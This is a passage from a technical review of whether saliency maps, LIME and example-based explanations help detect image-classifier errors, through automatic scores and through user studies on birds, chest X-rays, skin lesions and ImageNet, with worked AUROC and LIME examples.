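| Prediction | Confidence | Share of heatmap on the bird | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Right | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Right | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
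| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Pairing each of the three right predictions with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. Confidence is higher for the right prediction in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In the sixth, the right prediction has a confidence of 0.45 and the wrong one 0.60. The heatmap share also has an AUROC of 0.83, but it misorders a different pair, in which the right prediction has a share of 0.50 and the wrong one 0.55. The sum of the two scores orders all six pairs correctly. If the heatmap share had ranked the predictions in the same order as confidence, its own AUROC would still have been 0.83, but adding it to confidence would not have raised the AUROC.

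A fair test compares how well confidence alone detects errors with how well confidence plus the explanation signal does, on images not used to decide how to combine the two. Many studies report only how well the explanation signal detects errors on its own.

### A cluster of cauliflower heatmaps

Leaves hide the head of a growing cauliflower, so farm workers feel for it by hand to judge whether it is ready to harvest. In *Reliability Scores from Saliency Map Clusters for Improved Image-based Harvest-Readiness Prediction*, Kierdorf and Roscher (2023) trained a network to predict from a photograph whether a plant would be ready within three days. It was right on 72.41% of the test photographs.

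To find the unreliable predictions, they made a heatmap for each of about 200 validation photographs. They compressed the 65,536 values of each map to 50 numbers and sorted the maps into eight clusters by similarity. The reliability score of cluster $q$ is its share of errors:

$$r_q = \frac{\text{wrong predictions in cluster } q}{\text{all predictions in cluster } q}$$

Despite the name, a higher score means a less reliable prediction. A new photograph gets the score of the cluster its heatmap most resembles, so scoring it doesn't require its true label.

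With Grad-CAM heatmaps, one cluster contained more than 70% of all the errors, and about 95% of the predictions in it were wrong. In the next worst cluster, 30% of the predictions were wrong, which amounted to six photographs. On the test set, 80% of the errors fell into the worst cluster. Kierdorf and Roscher also tried occlusion maps, which record how the output changes as a small patch slides across the image. The clusters from these maps all had similar error rates, mostly between 10% and 30%, so they did not help find errors.

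With only two classes, swapping the label corrects a wrong prediction. Kierdorf and Roscher swapped every predicted label in clusters with a score above 75%. Test accuracy rose to 88.14%, meaning about 30 more of the 194 test photographs were classified correctly. Well-calibrated confidence could never justify swapping a label, because the predicted class always has a probability of at least 50%. However, Kierdorf and Roscher did not check whether low confidence would have picked out the same photographs.

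The 95% error rate is also puzzling. The average heatmap of the bad cluster had no clear focus, and Kierdorf and Roscher conclude that the network found no distinctive features in those photographs. But a network with no useful information should be right about half the time, and to be wrong 95% of the time it would need as much information as it would to be right that often.

This result may have arisen because the true labels leaked into the heatmaps. Kierdorf and Roscher do not specify whether they computed the Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class or the true one. When a two-class network is wrong, the map for the true class may be almost blank, because Grad-CAM discards negative evidence. Blank maps would then form a cluster of mostly errors, but a farmer could not produce them for a plant whose true class is unknown. If the maps were for the predicted class, the result is much more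 interesting and worth trying to repeat on a larger dataset.

### Predictions that need more pixels

The size of an explanation can also serve as a warning. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for a set of pixels $A$ that guarantees the prediction. If the pixels in $A$ stay fixed, no small change to the others can alter the label:

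$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever } x'_A = x_A \text{ and } |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i \notin A$$

Here $x$ is the image, $x'$ an altered copy, $f$ the classifier's label and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed to a pixel, 5% for handwritten digits. The set must also be minimal, meaning that releasing any one of its pixels would break the guarantee. The algorithm releases pixels in batches, starting with those least likely to matter. After each release, a verification program tries to prove that the label cannot change. Pixels for which the proof fails stay in the explanation.

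A large explanation suggests an insecure prediction. Suppose an image has ten pixels, each of which can shift the gap between the top two logits by 0.1. If the gap is 0.85, eight pixels can vary without closing it, so the explanation consists of the two that must stay fixed. If the gap is 0.25, only two can vary, and the explanation grows to eight. A small gap also lowers confidence, so the two signals overlap. They differ when the network is unusually sensitive. If each pixel could shift the gap by 0.2, the explanation for an image with a gap of 0.85 would contain six pixels instead of two, although the confidence would be the same.

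For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the explanations averaged 177 of the 784 pixels when the answer was right and 399 when it was wrong. Wu and colleagues then took 500 right and 500 wrong predictions on digits, and as many on German traffic signs. They describe explanation size as "competitive" with maximum confidence at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones. A simple classifier that used both measures correctly labeled 82% of unseen digit predictions and 73% of traffic sign predictions as right or wrong, where guessing would give 50%. They did not train the same classifier on confidence alone, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

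The equal numbers of right and wrong answers also make the detector look more practical than it would be. The digit network was right 93.8% of the time, so 1,000 ordinary predictions would include 62 errors. If the detector correctly judged 82% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, it would catch 51 of those errors but also flag 169 right answers, so about three quarters of its warnings would be false alarms.

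Explaining each digit took 28 seconds on average, even for a network with only two hidden layers of ten neurons. Explanation size worked better for identifying images that did not belong in the task. When Wu and colleagues gave a digit network photographs of objects and traffic signs, explanation size separated them from digits with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.98, higher than those for confidence.

Attribution-based confidence also measures how easily a prediction changes, but it uses sampling instead of proof. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a method that estimates how much each input feature contributed to the prediction, uses those estimates to choose which features to alter in random nearby inputs, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. If 93 of 100 altered copies kept their prediction, the confidence would be 0.93. The result depends on the contribution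 estimates being accurate, which the document notes would need separate justification, and the document also recommends a second monitor for unfamiliar surroundings. A stable prediction can still be wrong, and in Kalita and Singh's tests with rotation and blur, stability was worse at detecting errors than ordinary confidence.

### Monitoring skin-lesion heatmaps at run time

A monitor can also compare the heatmaps of a classifier in use with those from its development. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Safer Skin Lesion Classification with Global Class Activation Probability Map Evaluation*, built one for skin-lesion classifiers. They compute a Grad-CAM map for every class and assign each pixel to the class with the highest value there. They then compare the resulting map with the outline of the lesion, measuring the share of the lesion it covers and the share of the surrounding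 skin it wrongly includes. During development, they work out the normal range for these two values. Predictions with values outside this range go to a person.

Paxton and colleagues tested two networks on two sets of lesion photographs, which they blurred to imitate poor conditions. A convolutional network, MobileNetV2, was right on about 80% of the images inside the normal range and about 30% of those outside it. Accuracy inside the range was also higher than among predictions with a probability above 50%, but this is a weak baseline because 50% is a low threshold with three classes. A fair test would have raised the threshold until both methods accepted the same number of images.

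The monitor's final version feeds the two heatmap numbers and the predicted probabilities into a second classifier, which predicts whether the diagnosis is right. Its best results were for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On the 2019 photographs, it correctly identified 95–96% of the transformer's right answers and 83–89% of its wrong ones. However, for the same network and photographs, the heatmap numbers correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.12 for lesion coverage and 0.03 for the other). Most of the second classifier's performance therefore probably came from the probabilities. Paxton and colleagues do not report a run without the heatmap numbers, which would have settled this.

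They also show a wrong diagnosis with a heatmap concentrated on the lesion, so a model can focus on the right region and still misinterpret it. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) gives a similar example from a model that answers questions about pictures. With 54.6% confidence, the model denied that a clearly visible collar was there, although its attention was more tightly focused than on about 85% of the other examples.

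### The comparison on chest X-rays

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* provides the fair comparison that the earlier studies lack. The researchers trained two networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in the United States, then tested them on X-rays from that center, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, each network classified up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia, as present or absent. Between 47% and 66% of the positive classifications were wrong, so there were many errors to detect.

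The heatmap score measured how strongly a map concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heatmap inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heatmap, $E$ is 1.5. The main confidence signal was the distance between the network's score for a finding and the threshold for reporting it. The researchers call this distance the margin, although it does not involve a runner-up class. They combined the margin with a check on whether the network gave a similar probability for the mirror image. They fitted this combination with and without $E$ on half of the NIH test patients, then tested both versions on the other half and at the new hospitals.

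The results for positive decisions by the convolutional network were as follows:

| Hospital | AUROC of heatmap score alone | AUROC of distance from threshold alone | Change from adding heatmap score to the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the other network, a vision transformer, the change was never more than +0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the study rules out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

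Adding the heatmap score made detection worse in Hanoi, even though the score contained some information there. At the training hospital, predictions with heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong once confidence was taken into account, so the fitted combination treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentration was instead a sign that the prediction was correct. Much of this reversal probably came from a different mix of findings and errors. When the researchers refitted the combination with labels from Hanoi, the gain was still only 0.009, too small to distinguish from zero.

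Local labels helped more with findings that a network had missed. With those labels, adding the heatmap score improved AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 and 0.052 for the two networks at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. When a network's output was below the reporting threshold, a concentrated heatmap often indicated that the network had narrowly missed a finding. Using heatmaps this way requires labelled cases from each new hospital, and the researchers argue that those cases would be better used to adjust the thresholds.

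The test is limited because $E$ counts the whole chest as relevant, so a heatmap focused on the healthy lung can score as well as one focused on the diseased lung. The convolutional network's typical $E$ was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both right and wrong decisions. A more precise measure might identify errors better. Disagreement between explanation methods might too, but the study did not test it as an error signal.

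There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from Grad-CAM in networks like the convolutional one here. Before the method removes negative values, the map's values sum to the class's logit, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map therefore adds only the location of the evidence already included in the score. False positives and true positives both usually rest on strong evidence inside the chest, so location is unlikely to tell them apart.

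Shin and Kim found a similar overlap in scores computed from a network's internal features. Comparing an image only with training images of its predicted class, instead of with all training images, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence. To find information that confidence lacked, they removed the 512 main directions of variation from the features and measured how far the remainder lay from that of correctly classified training images in the predicted class. Adding this distance to confidence matched or improved AUROC in 379 of 385 tests on altered or unfamiliar images, and the worst loss was 0.0002. The combined score requires no explanation method, so it is a stronger baseline for new heatmap scores to beat.

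### When a bee has the right label and the wrong rule

Explanations in words can come with a confidence score of their own. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, explain photographs of bees with rules supplied by experts. A bumble bee, for example, must have a fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. Separate predictors estimate whether each of four such concepts is present. The method combines their outputs with the classifier's label, allows for how often each tends to be wrong, and gives every rule $r$ a score $w(r)$. The confidence of the chosen rule is its share of the total:

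$$\text{Conf}(r) = \frac{w(r)}{\sum_{r'} w(r')}$$

One network, ConvNeXt V2-L, labelled 99.7% of 600 test photographs correctly, but the method chose the correct rule for only 85.8%. At least 83 photographs therefore had the right label and the wrong rule. The rules interpret the concept predictions and do not reconstruct how the classifier reached its label, so these cases do not show that the network was right for the wrong reason. The concept predictors may instead have failed on field photographs where a leg was out of view.

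Each bee group has one rule, so a wrong rule implies a wrong label. Flagging every case where the label implied by the rule differs from the classifier's label would work poorly here, catching at most two errors and flagging at least 83 correct answers. On a set of synthetic images, by contrast, the labels implied by the rules were right 85.3% of the time, while a weak classifier was right 39.0% of the time. Checking a classifier against concept predictions can help when the classifier is poor, but it can do harm when the concept predictors are weaker than the classifier.

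The average rule confidence for ConvNeXt V2-L was 96.7%, well above its rule accuracy of 85.8%. Mirhaji and colleagues do not treat this confidence as validated, because it only measures how well a rule scores relative to the other candidates. If two rules score 0.0004 and 0.00001, the first gets a confidence of 98% even though both fit badly. The rules also mention different numbers of concepts, so their scores are based on different amounts of evidence. Across 12 networks, average confidence tended to rise with rule accuracy (rank correlation 0.64), but this does not show that low confidence identifies individual mistakes.

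The test data add further doubt because all 600 photographs also appear in the set that Mirhaji and colleagues used to estimate how often the classifier confuses the groups. In addition, the correct concepts came from a fixed list for each group, and nobody confirmed that they were visible in each photograph. For example, a green sweat bee counts as carrying pollen on its hind legs even if the photograph shows none.

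### Why an error detector misses bad reasons

All these detectors aim to predict whether an answer is correct. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, trained a small network to do this explicitly, using a classifier's logits to output 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On ordinary errors, the network only slightly outperformed confidence, with AUROCs of 0.878 against 0.863 on partly covered digits and 0.698 against 0.676 on CIFAR-10.

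With squared error as the training objective, which Aigrain and Detyniecki used, the ideal detector outputs

$$g(s) = P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{signal} = s)$$

This formula does not include the reason for the answer. A correct answer counts as 1 whether the classifier relied on the bird or the rocks. Replacing the logits with a heatmap changes the signal $s$ but not the target.

A detector trained on heatmaps can even learn to treat reliance on a shortcut as a sign that an answer is correct. Suppose the shore classifier from the cormorant example labels 1,000 photographs of cormorant A. It is right on all 950 with rocks, where the heatmap highlights the rocks, and wrong on all 50 without them, where the heatmap highlights the bird. A detector trained on these heatmaps would learn that highlighted rocks mean a correct answer. It would have a perfect AUROC of 1 but flag none of the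 answers that depended on the shortcut.

The two cormorant classifiers showed that low confidence cannot distinguish an answer based on the rocks from one based on the bird. Telling them apart requires removing the rocks or specifying which evidence is acceptable, as Paxton and colleagues did with their lesion outlines. But if a detector learns how to use this information only from whether predictions were correct, it may ignore the information or even use it in reverse. The combination fitted at the NIH hospital reversed it by counting a focus on the chest against a prediction.

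## Do heatmaps help people spot a classifier's mistakes?

An automatic detector reduces each heatmap to a number, which loses most of what a person could see in it. For example, someone who notices that the heatmap for "gull" is brightest on a patch of sky might doubt the label. Testing whether people catch mistakes this way requires a control group that sees only the label and the confidence.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports an experiment that included such a group. Participants saw a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and had to accept or reject the label. The network, ResNet-34, labels 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The researchers ran the experiment once with ImageNet photographs and once with Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120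 breeds. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 161 lay participants for ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs. Each participant judged 30 photographs with one kind of help.

### Five kinds of help

Before every question, all participants read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three random training photographs of it. The control group therefore had examples too, and then saw only the label and its confidence. The other groups also saw one of the following:

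- **Grad-CAM maps.**
- **Extremal perturbation maps.** This method searches for the part of the image, of a fixed size, that gives the network the highest confidence in its label. The researchers ran it for 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image and added the results, so pixels chosen every time scored highest.
- **Salient-object maps.** A separate network highlighted the most eye-catching object in the picture. These maps look like explanations but contain no information about the classifier or its label, which makes them a useful control.
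- **Nearest neighbours.** Participants saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that most resembled the new photograph in the network's own features.

To find the nearest neighbours, the method measures the distance between the new photograph $x$ and each training photograph $x'$ of the predicted class:

$$d(x, x') = \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert_2$$

$h(x)$ is the list of numbers that the last convolutional layer produces for a photograph $x$. If each list had only two numbers, a photograph at (3, 1) would be a distance of 1 from a training photograph at (3, 2) and 5 from one at (0, 5). In one case, the network called a bee-eater a "lorikeet", so participants saw three lorikeets. The bee-eater lacked their blue and orange pattern.

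### Results by difficulty

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen defined an image's difficulty by how well the classifier's confidence matched its correctness. On easy images, the classifier was either right with at least 80% confidence or wrong with less than 30%. On hard images, it was either right with less than 30% confidence or wrong with at least 80%. On medium images, its confidence was between 40% and 60%. Each level contained 50 right and 50 wrong labels. Someone who ignored the images and accepted every label with more than 50% confidence would score 100% on the easy images and zero on the hard ones.

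These were the shares of correct judgements on ImageNet, leaving out another 150 mislabelled images that the researchers had altered to fool the network:

| Help | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard, label right | Hard, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.4% | 73.6% | 59.6% | 75.5% | 43.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 87.5% | 75.2% | 58.7% | 78.8% | 40.2% |
| Extremal perturbation | 91.8% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 78.6% | 37.4% |
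| Salient object | 89.3% | 72.1% | 55.5% | 67.0% | 43.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.7% | 71.1% | 65.0% | 83.9% | 44.8% |

At every difficulty level, participants shown Grad-CAM heatmaps scored within about two points of those shown only the classifier's confidence. Participants shown nearest neighbours did better on easy and hard images but not on medium ones. The labels may be part of the reason, since about 63% of the medium images this group misjudged had debatable official labels, the problem Kertész found throughout ImageNet.

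On hard images that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence, participants accepted 75.5% of the labels with confidence scores alone, 78.8% with Grad-CAM and 83.9% with nearest neighbours. Each figure rests on about 100 judgements, so it could be off by seven or eight points. The 3.3-point gain with Grad-CAM is well within that error, and the 8.4-point gain with nearest neighbours is only suggestive. On the dog images, the acceptance rates were 64.4%, 59.4% and 60.4%, in the same order, so neither method gave a consistent benefit.

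At 45% confidence, the cormorant photograph would count as medium. Participants accepted the labels on 88.8% of correctly labelled medium ImageNet images when shown confidence alone, 90.4% with Grad-CAM and 86.8% with nearest neighbours.

### Where Grad-CAM's gain came from

Half the labels behind these results were wrong, far more than in ordinary use, so Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also weighted the results by how common each kind of image is in ImageNet. The weighted accuracy was 84.8% with confidence alone and 88.8% with Grad-CAM.

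Of the 4.0-point gain with heatmaps, 3.9 points came from right labels with a confidence of at least 80%. Participants accepted 98.0% of these with Grad-CAM and 92.2% without it. Grad-CAM did not help them find mistakes in the controlled set, where they rejected 59.4% of the wrong labels with it and 60.8% without it.

A simple confidence threshold did about as well as people who saw only confidence. The study reports 80.8% accuracy for the best threshold on ImageNet, but that figure includes photographs with intermediate confidences, which the human results leave out. On the three confidence levels used in the human results, a rule that rejected every label below 60% would be right 84.5% of the time. On the dogs, a rule that accepted every label above 40% would be right 84.6% of the time. People reached 76.5% there with confidence alone and 82.9% with nearest neighbours, the best result of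 any group. These thresholds were chosen with hindsight, but they show that human judgement added little on the dogs.

### How an explanation can make a wrong label convincing

Accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong is known as over-reliance. On the dogs, some explanations increased it:

| Help | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 75.1% | 58.3% |
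| Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Salient object | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% |

The better people can tell right labels from wrong ones, the larger the gap should be between the percentage of right labels they accept and the percentage of wrong labels they accept. The gap was about 17 percentage points with confidence alone, with Grad-CAM and with salient-object maps, but only 12 points with extremal perturbation and 13 with nearest neighbours. Participants with salient-object maps rejected the most wrong labels, but only because they rejected more labels of every kind. Their higher rejection rate didn't reflect better information about the classifier, because the maps contained none.

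Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen suggest why the other explanations were persuasive. When the network mistook an Eskimo dog for a malamute, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation highlighted the dog's face. That is a sensible place to look, so the maps seemed to support the label, although they would also have suited the correct breed. The nearest-neighbours method picked the malamutes most similar to the dog in the photograph, and lay participants could not tell them apart from it.

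Later studies also found that an explanation adds little once people know the AI's answer. In the 2026 study *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people solved visual puzzles with an AI's suggested answers. The answers produced the main gain, and adding heatmaps, written explanations or predicted probabilities brought no clear further improvement. People who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for people who read a language model's explanations, but the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

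*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that explain predictions by comparison with typical cases, describes a study in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but adding its explanations gave no significant further improvement.

### Uninformative maps or unreadable ones?

Heatmaps did not help people find mistakes. The maps may contain nothing useful beyond the confidence scores, or they may contain useful information that people cannot interpret. Better displays and training would help only in the second case.

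The chest X-ray comparison supports the first possibility, because a heatmap score added almost no information beyond the confidence score, even though no person had to interpret the map. But the heatmap score measured only how strongly the map focused on the chest, and a person might notice something else.

A small pilot in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) suggests that heatmaps can give people some help in spotting a classifier's mistakes. Its 33 participants saw bird photographs with explanations but without the predicted labels, and judged whether each prediction was right. With Grad-CAM, they averaged 64.6% across right and wrong predictions, where guessing would give 50%. But the study collected only 99 judgements per method, and it had no group without explanations for comparison. Participants may have judged by the photographs alone, guessing that a network would struggle with unclear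 ones.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people predict a network's output in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Sixty-four participants with technical backgrounds predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new pictures. They first studied 12 similar pictures along with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false detections. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score back through its layers to the pixels.

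Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and equals less than one extra correct prediction per 14 pictures. Both groups were worst at predicting errors. Participants expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43%. The heatmaps covered only the example pictures, so participants had to work out what those heatmaps implied for a new picture.

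In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of explanations to separate it from people's ability to use them. They simulated an AI that classified graphs of values over time, so they knew which part of each graph determined the AI's answer. The 200 participants saw highlighting that overlapped with this part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and learned to predict the AI's answers. Their predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%. But even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The task did not involve photographs, but it shows that a correct explanation can fail because people do not understand it.

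Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen repeated their ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM scored 68.0%, and the six who used nearest neighbours scored 76.7%. Such small groups allow only a rough comparison, but the results give no sign that familiarity with Grad-CAM makes its maps more useful.

Researchers often score heatmaps automatically to avoid the expense of user studies. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen checked three common scores, all of which compare the map with a box that people drew around the labelled object. One is based on whether the map's brightest point lies inside the box, and the others measure how well the highlighted region overlaps with it. On correctly labelled images, none of the scores predicted human performance well. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, while the correlations for extremal perturbation and for the dog images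 lay between −0.12 and 0.07. One reason is that people can often recognise an object without the map. A map can also score well by covering the object, whether or not the network used it.

Heatmaps leave people to work out what a bright region means. A concept bottleneck model avoids this by detecting named features, such as a striped chest, and calculating the label from them. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 342 people classify photographs of two sparrow species. Seeing the detected features as well as the model's label did not significantly improve people's accuracy, which was 82%, compared with 79% for the label alone. Another group could correct the features and see the label change. Those who did so at least once reached 86%, significantly more than with the label alone, although they may simply have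 been more attentive.

### Showing examples of rival classes

In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed one group of people the closest training photograph from each of the five most probable classes, because nearest neighbours from the predicted class alone cannot show that another species fits better. A second group saw five photographs from the predicted class. Both groups saw equal numbers of right and wrong bird labels, and neither saw confidence scores.

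Participants rejected 49.3% of wrong labels when they saw examples from five classes, compared with 22.3% when all the examples came from one class. They also accepted fewer right labels, 79.8% instead of 91.0%. The examples from five classes made people more suspicious, as the salient-object maps had, but they also helped people tell right labels from wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels grew from 13 to 29 points, and average accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%.

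The benefit of rival examples depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The classifier in this experiment was right 88.6% of the time, so 1,000 ordinary predictions would contain about 114 errors. At the measured rates, rival examples would help people catch 31 more of these errors but make them reject 99 more correct labels. This would lower overall accuracy, but it could be worthwhile if a wrong label is dangerous and a second check takes little effort.

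The choice of examples matters even within one class. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested 98 people on handwritten digits from Kannada, an Indian script chosen to be unfamiliar. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours, and the other saw examples closer to a typical digit of the predicted class. Typical examples made mismatches easier to see, and the people shown them judged 70% of predictions correctly, compared with 65% for the other group. Ratings of right predictions were almost the same in both groups. Neither group worked from confidence alone, so the study does not show that typical examples are better than a confidence score.

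Showing alternative answers does not always prevent over-reliance, especially when the AI is uncertain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test questions on which an AI had low confidence. Help based on the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and 61% of people still adopted its suggestion.

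Interactive explanations can also mislead. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy* (2024), people could direct a bird classifier's attention to chosen parts of a photograph. In one example, doing so changed the label from the correct "Rufous Hummingbird" to "Anna Hummingbird", which made people more likely to reject the correct label.

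### Why accepting a right label can be a mistake

As with the automatic error detectors, success in accept-or-reject tests means spotting wrong labels, not spotting labels based on the wrong features. A participant who rejects the shore classifier's correct label because the classifier relied on the rocks is marked wrong.

The network correctly labelled one of the hard images "caldron", a large cooking pot, with a confidence below 30%. According to Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, the nearest neighbours included a similar scene with the same man, which helped participants accept the label. But the match could also mean that the network had recognised the man or the setting instead of the pot. Covering the man and running the network again would help to check this.

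Heatmaps may also draw people's attention away from a possible shortcut. When Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network used, those who saw heatmaps more often named parts such as a horse's legs or tail, while those who did not more often mentioned the background and colours. The study did not establish which features the network relied on, so the heatmaps may have corrected a false suspicion or hidden a real influence. They could hide one because properties of a whole image, such as contrast, do not show up as a bright region.

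*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested more directly whether people understood a network's reasons. Fifty people looked at heatmaps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to the network, and the researchers checked their answers against an approximate measure of the truth. People chose the right concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

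## Wolves in snow and lung scans: explanations from a local surrogate model

Heatmaps did little to help people catch individual wrong labels, but finding a fault in the classifier itself is a different task, because a person can compare several predictions and notice that the same irrelevant feature recurs. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanations came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. A 2026 study of lung scans used LIME to argue that three accurate networks reach their predictions in different ways, but its evidence is much weaker.

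### How LIME explains one image

LIME needs no access to the inside of a classifier. It changes the image, watches how the output changes, and summarises the results in a much simpler model that holds only around that image. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a husky in snow "wolf", with a probability of 0.90. LIME then takes five steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels. This invented example has only two, the snow and the dog.
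2. Make copies of the photograph with some patches switched off, which means covering them with a plain colour.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original. In this example, each missing patch halves the weight.
5. Fit a linear model that estimates the recorded probabilities from the patches present, and read off its coefficients.

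| Copy | Probability of "wolf" | Weight | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and dog | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Snow only | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Dog only | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at 0.21, adds 0.63 if the snow is present and adds 0.03 if the dog is. LIME would therefore highlight the snow. The estimates are slightly off because the dog raises the probability by 0.10 when the snow is present and lowers it by 0.10 when the snow is absent, and a linear model cannot represent both effects. The dog's coefficient is positive because the fit gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and it would be exactly zero if all copies had equal weight.

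In general, LIME makes $n$ altered copies of an image and chooses the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bigl(f(x_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the copies, and $z_i$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches it contains. The classifier's probability for the copy is $f(x_i)$, and the linear model's estimate is $g(z_i)$. The weight is $w_i = \exp(-D(x, x_i)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original image $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to limit the number of patches with nonzero coefficients, to ten in their first image example.

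In that example, Google's Inception network was unsure, giving the picture 32% for "electric guitar", 24% for "acoustic guitar" and 21% for "Labrador". The guitar was acoustic, so the second-ranked label was correct. LIME highlighted the fretboard as evidence for "electric guitar". Ribeiro and colleagues took this as a reason to trust the network despite the error, since an acoustic guitar has a similar fretboard.

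A real photograph has far more than two patches. Fifty patches allow about $10^{15}$ different copies, so LIME tries a random sample, typically 1,000. A second run draws a different sample and can produce a different explanation.

### Wolves, huskies and 27 students

For the wolf experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then fitted a linear classifier to features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the bottom of the image showed snow or a light background, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

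The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten test photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

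| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

A rise from 12 to 25 is too large to be due to chance, even in such a small group. The researchers also knew that the classifier relied on snow, so they could be sure that an explanation highlighting the snow was correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence that LIME can draw trained people's attention to a shortcut that many of them would otherwise miss.

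But the ten photographs already contained strong hints. The background accounted for every prediction, including both errors, and 12 students had suspected it before they saw any explanation. Splitting the results by background would have shown that the classifier was right on all eight photographs with the usual background and wrong on the other two. If every wolf in the test photographs had stood in snow and no husky had, there would have been no errors to reveal the problem. LIME would have been more useful in that case, but the experiment does not show how many students it would have convinced. Snow is also easier to see and name than a faint difference in contrast.

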